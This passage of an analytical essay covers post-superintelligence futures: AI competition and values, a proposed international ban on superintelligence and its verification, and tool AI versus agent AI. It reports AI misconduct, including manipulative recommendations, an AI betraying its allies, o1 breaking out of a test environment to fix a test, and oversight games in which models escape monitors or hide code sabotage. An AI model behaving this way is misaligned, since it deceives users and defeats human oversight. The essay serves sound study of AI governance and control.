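How much locusts could take therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier in space at about 80 percent, because attackers have to cross enormous distances and whoever reaches a star system first can protect it with a small part of its resources. The commenter concluded that ignoring locusts would lose around 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is struck by how often people tell him they are confident that defenders have the advantage,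 when nobody has experience of war between stars.

The same commenter warned that the most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets and so take a lot of resources to defend. Someone might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter thought there was about a 40 percent chance that this is possible. If it is, a party with few resources could destroy what everyone else has, so secure borders would not be enough. The commenter also argued that if the first to arrive can keep a star system forever, everyone has a reason to launch early, and those who want to think carefully about what to do with the stars are the most likely to lose the race.

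### Values that competition might produce

Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, disputes the idea that competition leaves only a drive to grow. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Humans also evolved under harsh competition. Millidge argues that affection and friendship evolved because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, while anger helps people punish cheats. If so, competition among AI systems might produce similar values.

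Millidge thinks this requires agents that have roughly equal power, gain from trade, communicate well and remember how others have behaved. They must also have limited computing power. In his view, a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" is a shortcut that saves people from calculating the consequences of every theft. An AI able to do that calculation each time might behave well for as long as it benefited from doing so, without having values in the usual sense.

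AI systems may fall short of some of these conditions and exceed others. A very large gap in power would remove the strongest system's need for allies, though Millidge stresses that being stronger than any one rival is much easier than being stronger than all of them together. AI systems might read one another's internal states and catch nearly every deception. That would make cooperation more secure but reduce the need for the values that evolved to guard against betrayal.

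The replies to the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* mostly question whether cooperation that arises from competition would be worth having. One commenter distinguishes caring about friends for their own sake from cooperating because it is useful, and expects a strategic AI to betray its allies once cooperation stops being useful. Another notes that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third points to how humans have treated other animals. Millidge still thinks that many kinds of competition may lead to cooperation, but he conceded that it need not include humans or produce values they would call good.

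Competition might also end if the competitors merge. AI systems could combine their goals and share thoughts directly, which would remove many of the coordination problems that limit the size of empires. Millidge thinks the result could be a singleton, and that it would probably last. He hopes its values would be broadly appealing, because minds would refuse to join unless it offered them something. A commenter replied that the singleton might not have to offer much. A mind that wanted staples and had 1 percent of the bargaining power could gain by joining one that wanted paperclips, if the merged mind cared 1 percent about staples. On those terms, humans with little bargaining power would have little influence over what the merged mind wanted.

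## A lasting international ban on superintelligence

States could avoid a race to superintelligence by agreeing that nobody will build it. A ban would leave existing governments in place and wouldn't require anyone to solve alignment. But rivals who could each gain a great deal by breaking it would have to keep complying, even as the technology became cheaper.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They intend the ban to end once people know how to build superintelligence safely, but their draft has no expiry date. A permanent ban would need at least the same mechanisms.

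### The terms of the draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition, because a pause by either alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. The researchers expect the two powers to draw in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by threatening sanctions.

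Nobody can reliably predict a new AI's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the computation used in training, the process that sets an AI model's internal parameters. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Requires written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
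| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of models older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the upper limit. One was the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers had released many of these models for anyone to download. A treaty could not recall the released models, but it could stop people from making large improvements to them.

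To enforce the limits, states would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, they would find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, where they would use cameras, power measurements and records of network traffic to check that the owner was running existing AI models, not training new ones. They could also require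 slow cables between chips, since training needs far more communication between them than running a finished model does.

Better algorithms can make AI more capable without more chips, so states would also ban some research. The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work.

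If a state or company broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the state had joined the treaty. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

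Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be better than racing to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up the US technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets, and create openings for authoritarian abuse.

A more specific weakness is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of suspicious undeclared sites on their own territory. These inspections would need approval from the governing council, which would begin with only those two members and act by consensus. A veto would itself arouse suspicion, and each country would keep its own intelligence services, but the treaty's strongest tool for finding hidden projects could still fail in the two countries most able to run them.

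### Inspectors inside the laboratories

In the earlier cheating model, states that weigh the odds are deterred only if they expect a high chance of getting caught, about 89 percent when victory is worth 20 on that model's scale. No single detection method has to reach this figure, because four independent methods that each catch half of all hidden projects would together catch about 94 percent (1 − 0.5^4). But if the same trick could defeat all four, the combined chance might be little better than 50 percent.

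*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could walk through the data centres and question staff. Using people instead of equipment is the paper's reply to sceptics of a deal with China, who argue that nobody can yet build monitoring equipment that protects trade secrets and also resists tampering by a determined government.

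Most of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI to search the material and flag anything suspicious. This would let them enforce finer rules than a cap on computation, such as a limit on how long AI agents work without supervision or a ban on AI designing its own successors. They could also measure how much a model improves after further training and block its release if the gain is too large.

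The obvious objection is that each country would be handing its secrets to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja respond that spies and hackers can steal most of those secrets anyway. If so, a state that cheated might not keep its lead for long, which would make cheating less tempting. But the same theft would help a hidden project catch up with the declared ones.

Inspectors also need to find undeclared laboratories. Choussat and Khoja suggest comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips in known data centres, then checking for gaps with satellite images and electricity data. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

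American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades, and Choussat and Khoja take this as evidence that inspecting work logs is feasible. It is good evidence that rivals will admit inspectors, but it is less certain that the inspectors would understand what they saw, since a warhead is much easier to recognise than a forbidden experiment among thousands of permitted ones. Choussat and Khoja allow inspectors to search the logs using the AI of the company being inspected, but the inspectors would then also have to trust a system that the company had trained.

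### When a pause is in a state's interest

Verification helps only if governments want the agreement in the first place. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing. There are four inputs:

- Δ is the leading state's advantage in capability, with 0 meaning that the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all).
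- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the other state pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, this raises the chance of winning against an equal rival from 50 to 82 percent.

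Let P be a state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If it expects its rival to pause, it does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, pausing is at least as good when

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two equal rivals, these formulas give the following minimum values of C:

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
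|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6. This is the Preemption world described earlier. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust world, where each will pause if it believes the other will. Above 8.9, they are in what Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. A pause is easier to sustain when uncertainty is greater or the prize for winning is smaller.

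The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If C is above 3.6, both pause without having to trust each other. A pause can therefore be more secure when one side has a clear lead than when the two are level, provided the laggard is frightened enough.

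The model gives less support to a permanent ban than to a temporary pause. When both states pause, one of them still wins the contest, but safely, so two equal rivals each expect a payoff of 0.5. Under a permanent ban, neither wins. If each state valued that outcome at 0.3, with everything else as in the top row, C would have to be at least 3.2 instead of 1.6 to deter cheating. States would therefore have to fear superintelligence more to keep a permanent ban than to keep a pause.

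The model also has only two players, who choose once and know how far ahead or behind they are. Roussel and colleagues expect that more states would make a pause harder and that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier. They note that a governing party may put winning the next election ahead of the country's long-term interest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that experts, the public and governments increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks that November, and several governments then founded AI safety institutes. These steps show growing concern, but none required a government to give up an AI system it wanted. Concern would also have to stay high for generations, but a successful ban would prevent the disasters that might keep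 people afraid.

### The falling cost of a dangerous system

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Suppose that a dangerous system takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. If the amount needed falls by a factor of k each year, it drops below the limit after

t = ln 1000 / ln k years.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until the system fits under the limit |
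|---|---|
| To a third | 6.3 |
| To a half | 10 |
| By 10 percent | 66 |
| By 1 percent | 687 |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

Hidden clusters become more dangerous at the same rate. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 secret H100s would need about 32 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. After five years of progress at the historical rate, they could train an equally capable system in about seven weeks, so a cluster that inspectors could once safely overlook would be enough for a breakout.

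States could respond by lowering the limits. If the compute requirement halved each year, states would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP over ten years to keep the original safety margin, and 16 H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in under a day. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would also have to shrink from 16 chips to a single chip within four years, or within two and a half if the requirement fell at its historical rate. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

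The draft treaty's voting rules make its limits harder to tighten. The head of its technical body could lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it. But better algorithms weaken it without a vote, so if either country wanted looser limits, it would only have to veto tighter ones.

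This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If restrictions cut progress to 10 percent a year, the original limit would last for decades, which might be enough for a temporary ban. For the limit to last for centuries, progress would have to slow to about 1 percent a year, or the limit would have to be tightened regularly. The restrictions also have to cover approaches other than today's, because a different kind of AI might need far less computation. Scher and colleagues concede that research on such approaches might require only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

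AI that can do research makes a ban harder to verify. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were probably not capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if this changed, states would also have to control how people use finished models, which is much harder to check. By August 2026, Choussat and Khoja were treating limits on AI-run research as a central purpose of inspection. A ban adopted now would have to include these more intrusive controls from the start.

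### Ideas, surveillance and lost benefits

Under the draft treaty, states would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative while both chips and algorithms drive progress. They want the rules to be as narrow as possible, and they hope most researchers would comply because they want respectable, legal careers.

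Governments have restricted knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even by a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. US arms-export rules held back private work on cryptography until 1996. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments.

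These cases show that restrictions can work for a time, but none shows that a worldwide ban on an idea can last for centuries. Secrecy is also not the only barrier to building a nuclear bomb, since someone who learns how still needs uranium or plutonium. Someone who discovered a very efficient way to train AI might need only an ordinary computer.

Critics also fear that monitoring AI chips and researchers would give governments new tools of repression. Scher and colleagues reply that having no ban is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. Their argument is strongest in the early years, when inspectors need to watch only large data centres and a few thousand specialists. If a permanent ban eventually required governments to watch every computer,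 that surveillance could lead to the kind of tyranny the ban was meant to prevent.

The benefits people give up may also grow. Existing AI would remain available, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But people would go without whatever cures or wealth a safe superintelligence could have provided. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or who believes researchers have solved alignment, would have little reason to keep supporting the ban.

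Another objection is that the treaty allows too much. Because the world would keep its chips, a state that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they want people to be able to go on using existing AI and are optimistic about inspection. A government that cared only about making the ban last would probably dismantle them.

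### Lessons from arms control

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and has been in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues use these figures to show that international inspectors can monitor a large industry continuously.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most widely accepted nuclear treaty, has probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would have been, but the number has still grown. India, Pakistan and Israel developed weapons without joining, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the threat of sanctions. The world can survive a few more nuclear powers, but a ban on superintelligence could fail permanently the first time a state built it. Such a ban would therefore need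 a much better record than this treaty has.

Chemical disarmament is a more encouraging precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The convention also lets any member request an inspection of a suspicious site on another member's territory, and the inspections in the draft AI treaty are modelled on this provision. Inspectors can visit large data centres, just as they can visit chemical weapons plants.

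Biological weapons are harder to control through inspection than nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on review conferences every five years and voluntary confidence-building measures. Dangerous biological work can take place in a small laboratory with equipment that also has peaceful uses. AI is currently more like nuclear technology, because the most advanced work needs thousands of specialised chips. If the amount of computation needed keeps falling, AI will become more like biology, where inspection is weakest.

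Even a treaty with good inspections can end for political reasons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate most of their medium-range nuclear missiles, with inspections and no end date. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits. When such treaties fail, the parties can usually rebuild their weapons at a similar pace and deter each other again. But a state that left an AI treaty might gain an irreversible lead. For this reason, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips.

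Force is a less reliable way to stop a determined state. Scher and colleagues cite the 2010 Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear facilities in June 2025 as precedents for attacking AI projects. These show that powerful states will sometimes attack a weaker one to stop a dangerous programme, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone would bomb data centres in the United States or China, where the temptation to cheat and the danger of retaliation would be greatest.

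### What governments have agreed so far

Public support for a ban is much stronger than government support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

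The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a ban by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong argument against acting alone, but it doesn't show that a joint ban would fail.

Support for slowing down has since spread within the industry. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Slowing down would be a much smaller commitment than a ban, though it would need some of the same inspections.

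The US and Chinese governments began a formal dialogue on AI in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they would exchange views on its risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't imply any plan to limit superintelligence. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

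The main result Bessent announced from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The agreement limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build systems as powerful as they like. Bessent said that the countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation at the same meeting, while Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control.

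Scher and colleagues list hotlines and shared testing standards among the first steps towards a treaty, so the dialogue could still be useful. But American chip policy may make a ban harder to verify. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips days before the summit, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy as they tried to develop their own. Bessent thought the companies were probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will have a second supply chain to watch, and chipmaking will lose some of the concentration that makes it possible to verify a ban.

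## Tool AI under human oversight

Supporters of tool AI want to build very capable systems that leave the important decisions to humans. They hope this would keep most of the benefits that people would lose by banning superintelligence.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between tool AI and agent AI. The software scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow or ignore. In his account, quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise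 anything.

Whether this holds depends on how developers train the tool. Suppose an AI adviser can recommend plan A, worth 10 if the client follows it, or plan B, worth 7. Clients accept plan A half the time, but the adviser can describe plan B so flatteringly that they accept it 90 percent of the time. If developers reward the adviser for the results it gets, plan B scores 6.3 on average and plan A scores 5, so training favours the flattering recommendation. If they score each plan by what it would achieve once followed, plan A scores higher. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) draws the same distinction and argues that the second kind of training need not produce manipulation. He warns that competition may still favour AI with "perversely appealing" messages.

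Even an honest tool can mislead people if its summary of a plan leaves out the drawback that matters most to them. Bostrom raised the possibility that an oracle (a system that only answers questions) trained to answer accurately might steer its users towards easy questions, or give answers that make the world easier to predict.

Other writers would rule out only AIs with open-ended goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. An AI that spends a day writing a program and then stops is a service by that definition, but an agent by Karnofsky's, because it acts. Karnofsky's definition would exclude much of what AI companies sell in 2026. The looser definition would allow most of it, but regulators would have to judge when a long series of bounded tasks amounts to an open-ended goal.

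### Four designs

Drexler's proposal is called comprehensive AI services. Many systems would each do a particular job, such as translation or engineering design, and together they could do everything a general superintelligence could. One of the jobs would be developing new services, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

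Drexler's model includes no prohibitions and no enforcer. He expects developers to prefer bounded services because they are practical to build and control, and because general-purpose agents would add little of value. But he warns that such services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. If he is wrong about what developers will prefer, nothing in the model would stop them from building general-purpose agents.

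Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would rely on the law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A self-driving car is autonomous and intelligent but not general. A personal assistant can be autonomous and general with only modest intelligence, and an oracle that only answers questions can be general and highly intelligent without being autonomous. Aguirre would allow these systems under suitable regulation, but would prohibit superintelligence and bar developers from combining all three properties at or above the highest human level until they could show that the result was safe and controllable.

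Governments would enforce this with a cap on computation, liability for harm and a licensing system. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was at fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Courts could also order dangerous projects to stop.

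Liability deters a developer from removing human checks only if the developer can pay for the damage. Suppose removing the checks earns a company an extra $50 million a year but adds a 1 percent yearly chance of $10 billion in damage. If the company has to pay in full, its expected cost is $100 million a year, so it keeps the checks. A company worth only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $20 million a year, and removing the checks is still profitable. Aguirre would strengthen the deterrent by making every company involved in a system jointly responsible and some executives personally liable, in some cases under criminal law. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters. Under his licensing system, developers of the most capable AI would have to give numerical safety guarantees before building it.

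Aguirre wants humans to stay closely involved in what a system does and to make the key decisions. When a system acts alone, its makers would have to state the probability of failure and justify that figure. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the system down. Aguirre hopes that AI-written proofs will eventually cover complex programs and perhaps AI itself, but he calls this a very ambitious programme.

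Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025. One part of the system would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Developers would train the system to estimate what is true, without giving it goals to pursue in the world. It could help with research and also act as a guardrail for AI agents, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

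A guardrail's risk limit has to account for how often agents act. If it allows any action with up to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and the world's agents take a billion actions a year, it could allow up to 1,000 serious harms a year on average. Bengio's design also can't stop other developers from building agents without a guardrail. Governments would have to require one, and the arrangement would then include agents as well as tools.

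Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a tool-AI scenario for AI Pathways, a Foresight Institute project launched in 2025. In their scenario, developers scale up controllable systems with limited agency, which assist people instead of acting autonomously. Petrini and Erkers explore whether such systems could provide many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) describes tool AI as putting human oversight and democratic control first. When Erkers presented the scenario at the July 2025 workshop on post-AGI equilibria, its central requirement was coordination to limit agentic AGI. Petrini and Erkers meant it as one plausible future to discuss, alongside a more decentralised one, so it is much less of a legal blueprint than Aguirre's essay.

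### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues that tool AI is unstable because agents are more useful. A driver would rather be taken to his destination than get good directions and have to drive. Human approval also takes time, and it takes up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the AI and one for the person who checks its work. Removing the person saves 10 percent of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about five minutes, and removing the person makes the whole job 12 times faster. Companies and armies that keep the checker will then lose to those that don't, as cautious groups lost ground in the earlier growth example.

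Human reviewers may also stop improving an AI's decisions. In advanced chess, where people and computers play as teams, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess is a favourable case for machines because its rules never change and everyone agrees on what winning means. People may have more to contribute to decisions about housing or war, where they disagree about the aim.

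Gwern also argues that acting makes AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which examples to study, run experiments and learn from the results will generally learn more than one limited to the data people give it. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent could always restrict itself to giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it is only about capability. A hospital or a government might accept a less capable system if it was less likely to do something disastrous.

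A tool's own advice may also lead people to turn it into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan for reaching a goal makes the most effective use of the available resources, including the AI itself. A tool asked how to run a company might correctly answer that the company's owner should put the tool in charge.

One reply is that plenty of software has stayed passive. Spreadsheets and word processors wait for instructions, and versions that act unprompted haven't replaced them. Language models also acquired much of their intelligence by predicting existing text, without acting on the world. This is a fair objection to the claim that only agents can become intelligent, but it is less reassuring about safety. Gwern notes that the language model GPT-3 could imitate agents well, although it was trained only to predict text. A very good predictor may therefore already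 have most of what an agent needs.

Drexler replies that human oversight need not slow AI research. He argues that people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in it, so the AI can continue at full speed. This is reasonable for research that stays on a computer, where people can discard a bad result. It is less reassuring for a weapon or a trading system, which can do damage before anyone reviews what it did. Drexler also thinks competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. A cabinet that takes a month to decide on a treaty loses little by spending another day reviewing the AI's advice, but in a war between automated armies it might have only minutes to decide.

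Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or even stop adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Events since then have largely supported him on the economics. By late 2026 the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that companies build agents because their customers want them. It adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more like an agent, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

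Governments hardly tried to impose a legal limit, so this history doesn't show that one would fail. But it does mean that companies would lose more under a limit now. When Aguirre wrote his essay in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, and his rules would mostly have stopped companies from building something new. Now they might have to give up systems that already do much of their work.

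### How much people can oversee

Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than she does. She might approve a few large decisions, but couldn't follow how anyone reached them. A human in charge of a superintelligence would be worse off, and he compares the relationship to a fern controlling General Motors. He cites Ashby's law from control theory, which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways of varying. He says the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", which is weaker than a proof.

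Overseers of a tool, however, only have to judge its answers, not control everything it does, and some answers are much easier to check than to find. The factors of a large number can be hard to find, for example, but anyone can check them by multiplying them together. A plan for the economy is much harder to check, because people may not learn for decades whether it was good, and they will never see what the alternatives would have done.

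Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success changes as the gap in ability between the two systems widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, called Houdini. They rated each model separately in each role using the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with the model's score on a public ranking of general ability.

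The researchers then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system was 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
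| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In every game, the success rate falls further as the gap widens.

Encouragingly, the study also found that extra general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better mainly because their sabotaged programs worked more often, and the sabotage was no harder to detect. But human overseers can't raise their own general ability to keep up, so they would benefit only by relying on AI assistants.

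These figures assume that people supervise in stages where that improves the odds. A trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to check the next, and every stage has to succeed. If both sides gain equally from extra ability and neither role is easier, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds about 9 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 percent of the time. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, the single step succeeds half the time and the two smaller steps both succeed about 58 percent of the time. Stages therefore help when the task already favours the overseer. Aguirre doubts the whole approach. He imagines the fern persuading a six-year-old to look after it. The child writes instructions for a seven-year-old, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who probably won't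 care much about looking after a fern.

The experiments are a rough guide to the real problem. The overseers were AI models, and the researchers told the overseers' opponents to misbehave. A model's skill at escaping in a role-play may overstate or understate its skill at escaping from a real company. The models also date from early 2025 or before. Their successors are far more capable, which has widened the gap between AI and unaided humans. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

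Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if people have to pass such a test repeatedly. Let p be the chance of permanently losing control each time, and τ the time between tests. The time by which the chance of still being in control has fallen to a half is

t = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

Suppose oversight has the same independent chance p of failing each test. If p is 48.3 percent, the failure rate for Debate, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 50 percent after one test. If p is 1 percent, it takes 69 tests. A 90 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row requires p below about 0.1 percent. A limit on capability has a large advantage over oversight alone, because if developers stop building stronger systems, overseers no longer face a harder test with each new generation and can spend decades getting better at supervising the systems they have.

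### What would make it last

The limits would have to bind every developer, and cheating might be quicker than under a ban. A state that breaks a ban has to train a dangerous system in secret, whereas a state under a tool-AI regime already has a very capable system and may only need to connect its output to something that acts on it. If inspectors had an independent 50 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would almost certainly catch one that took a year, but would catch one that took two months only 75 percent of the time. In the earlier cheating model, deterrence requires about an 89 percent chance of detection when victory is worth 20.

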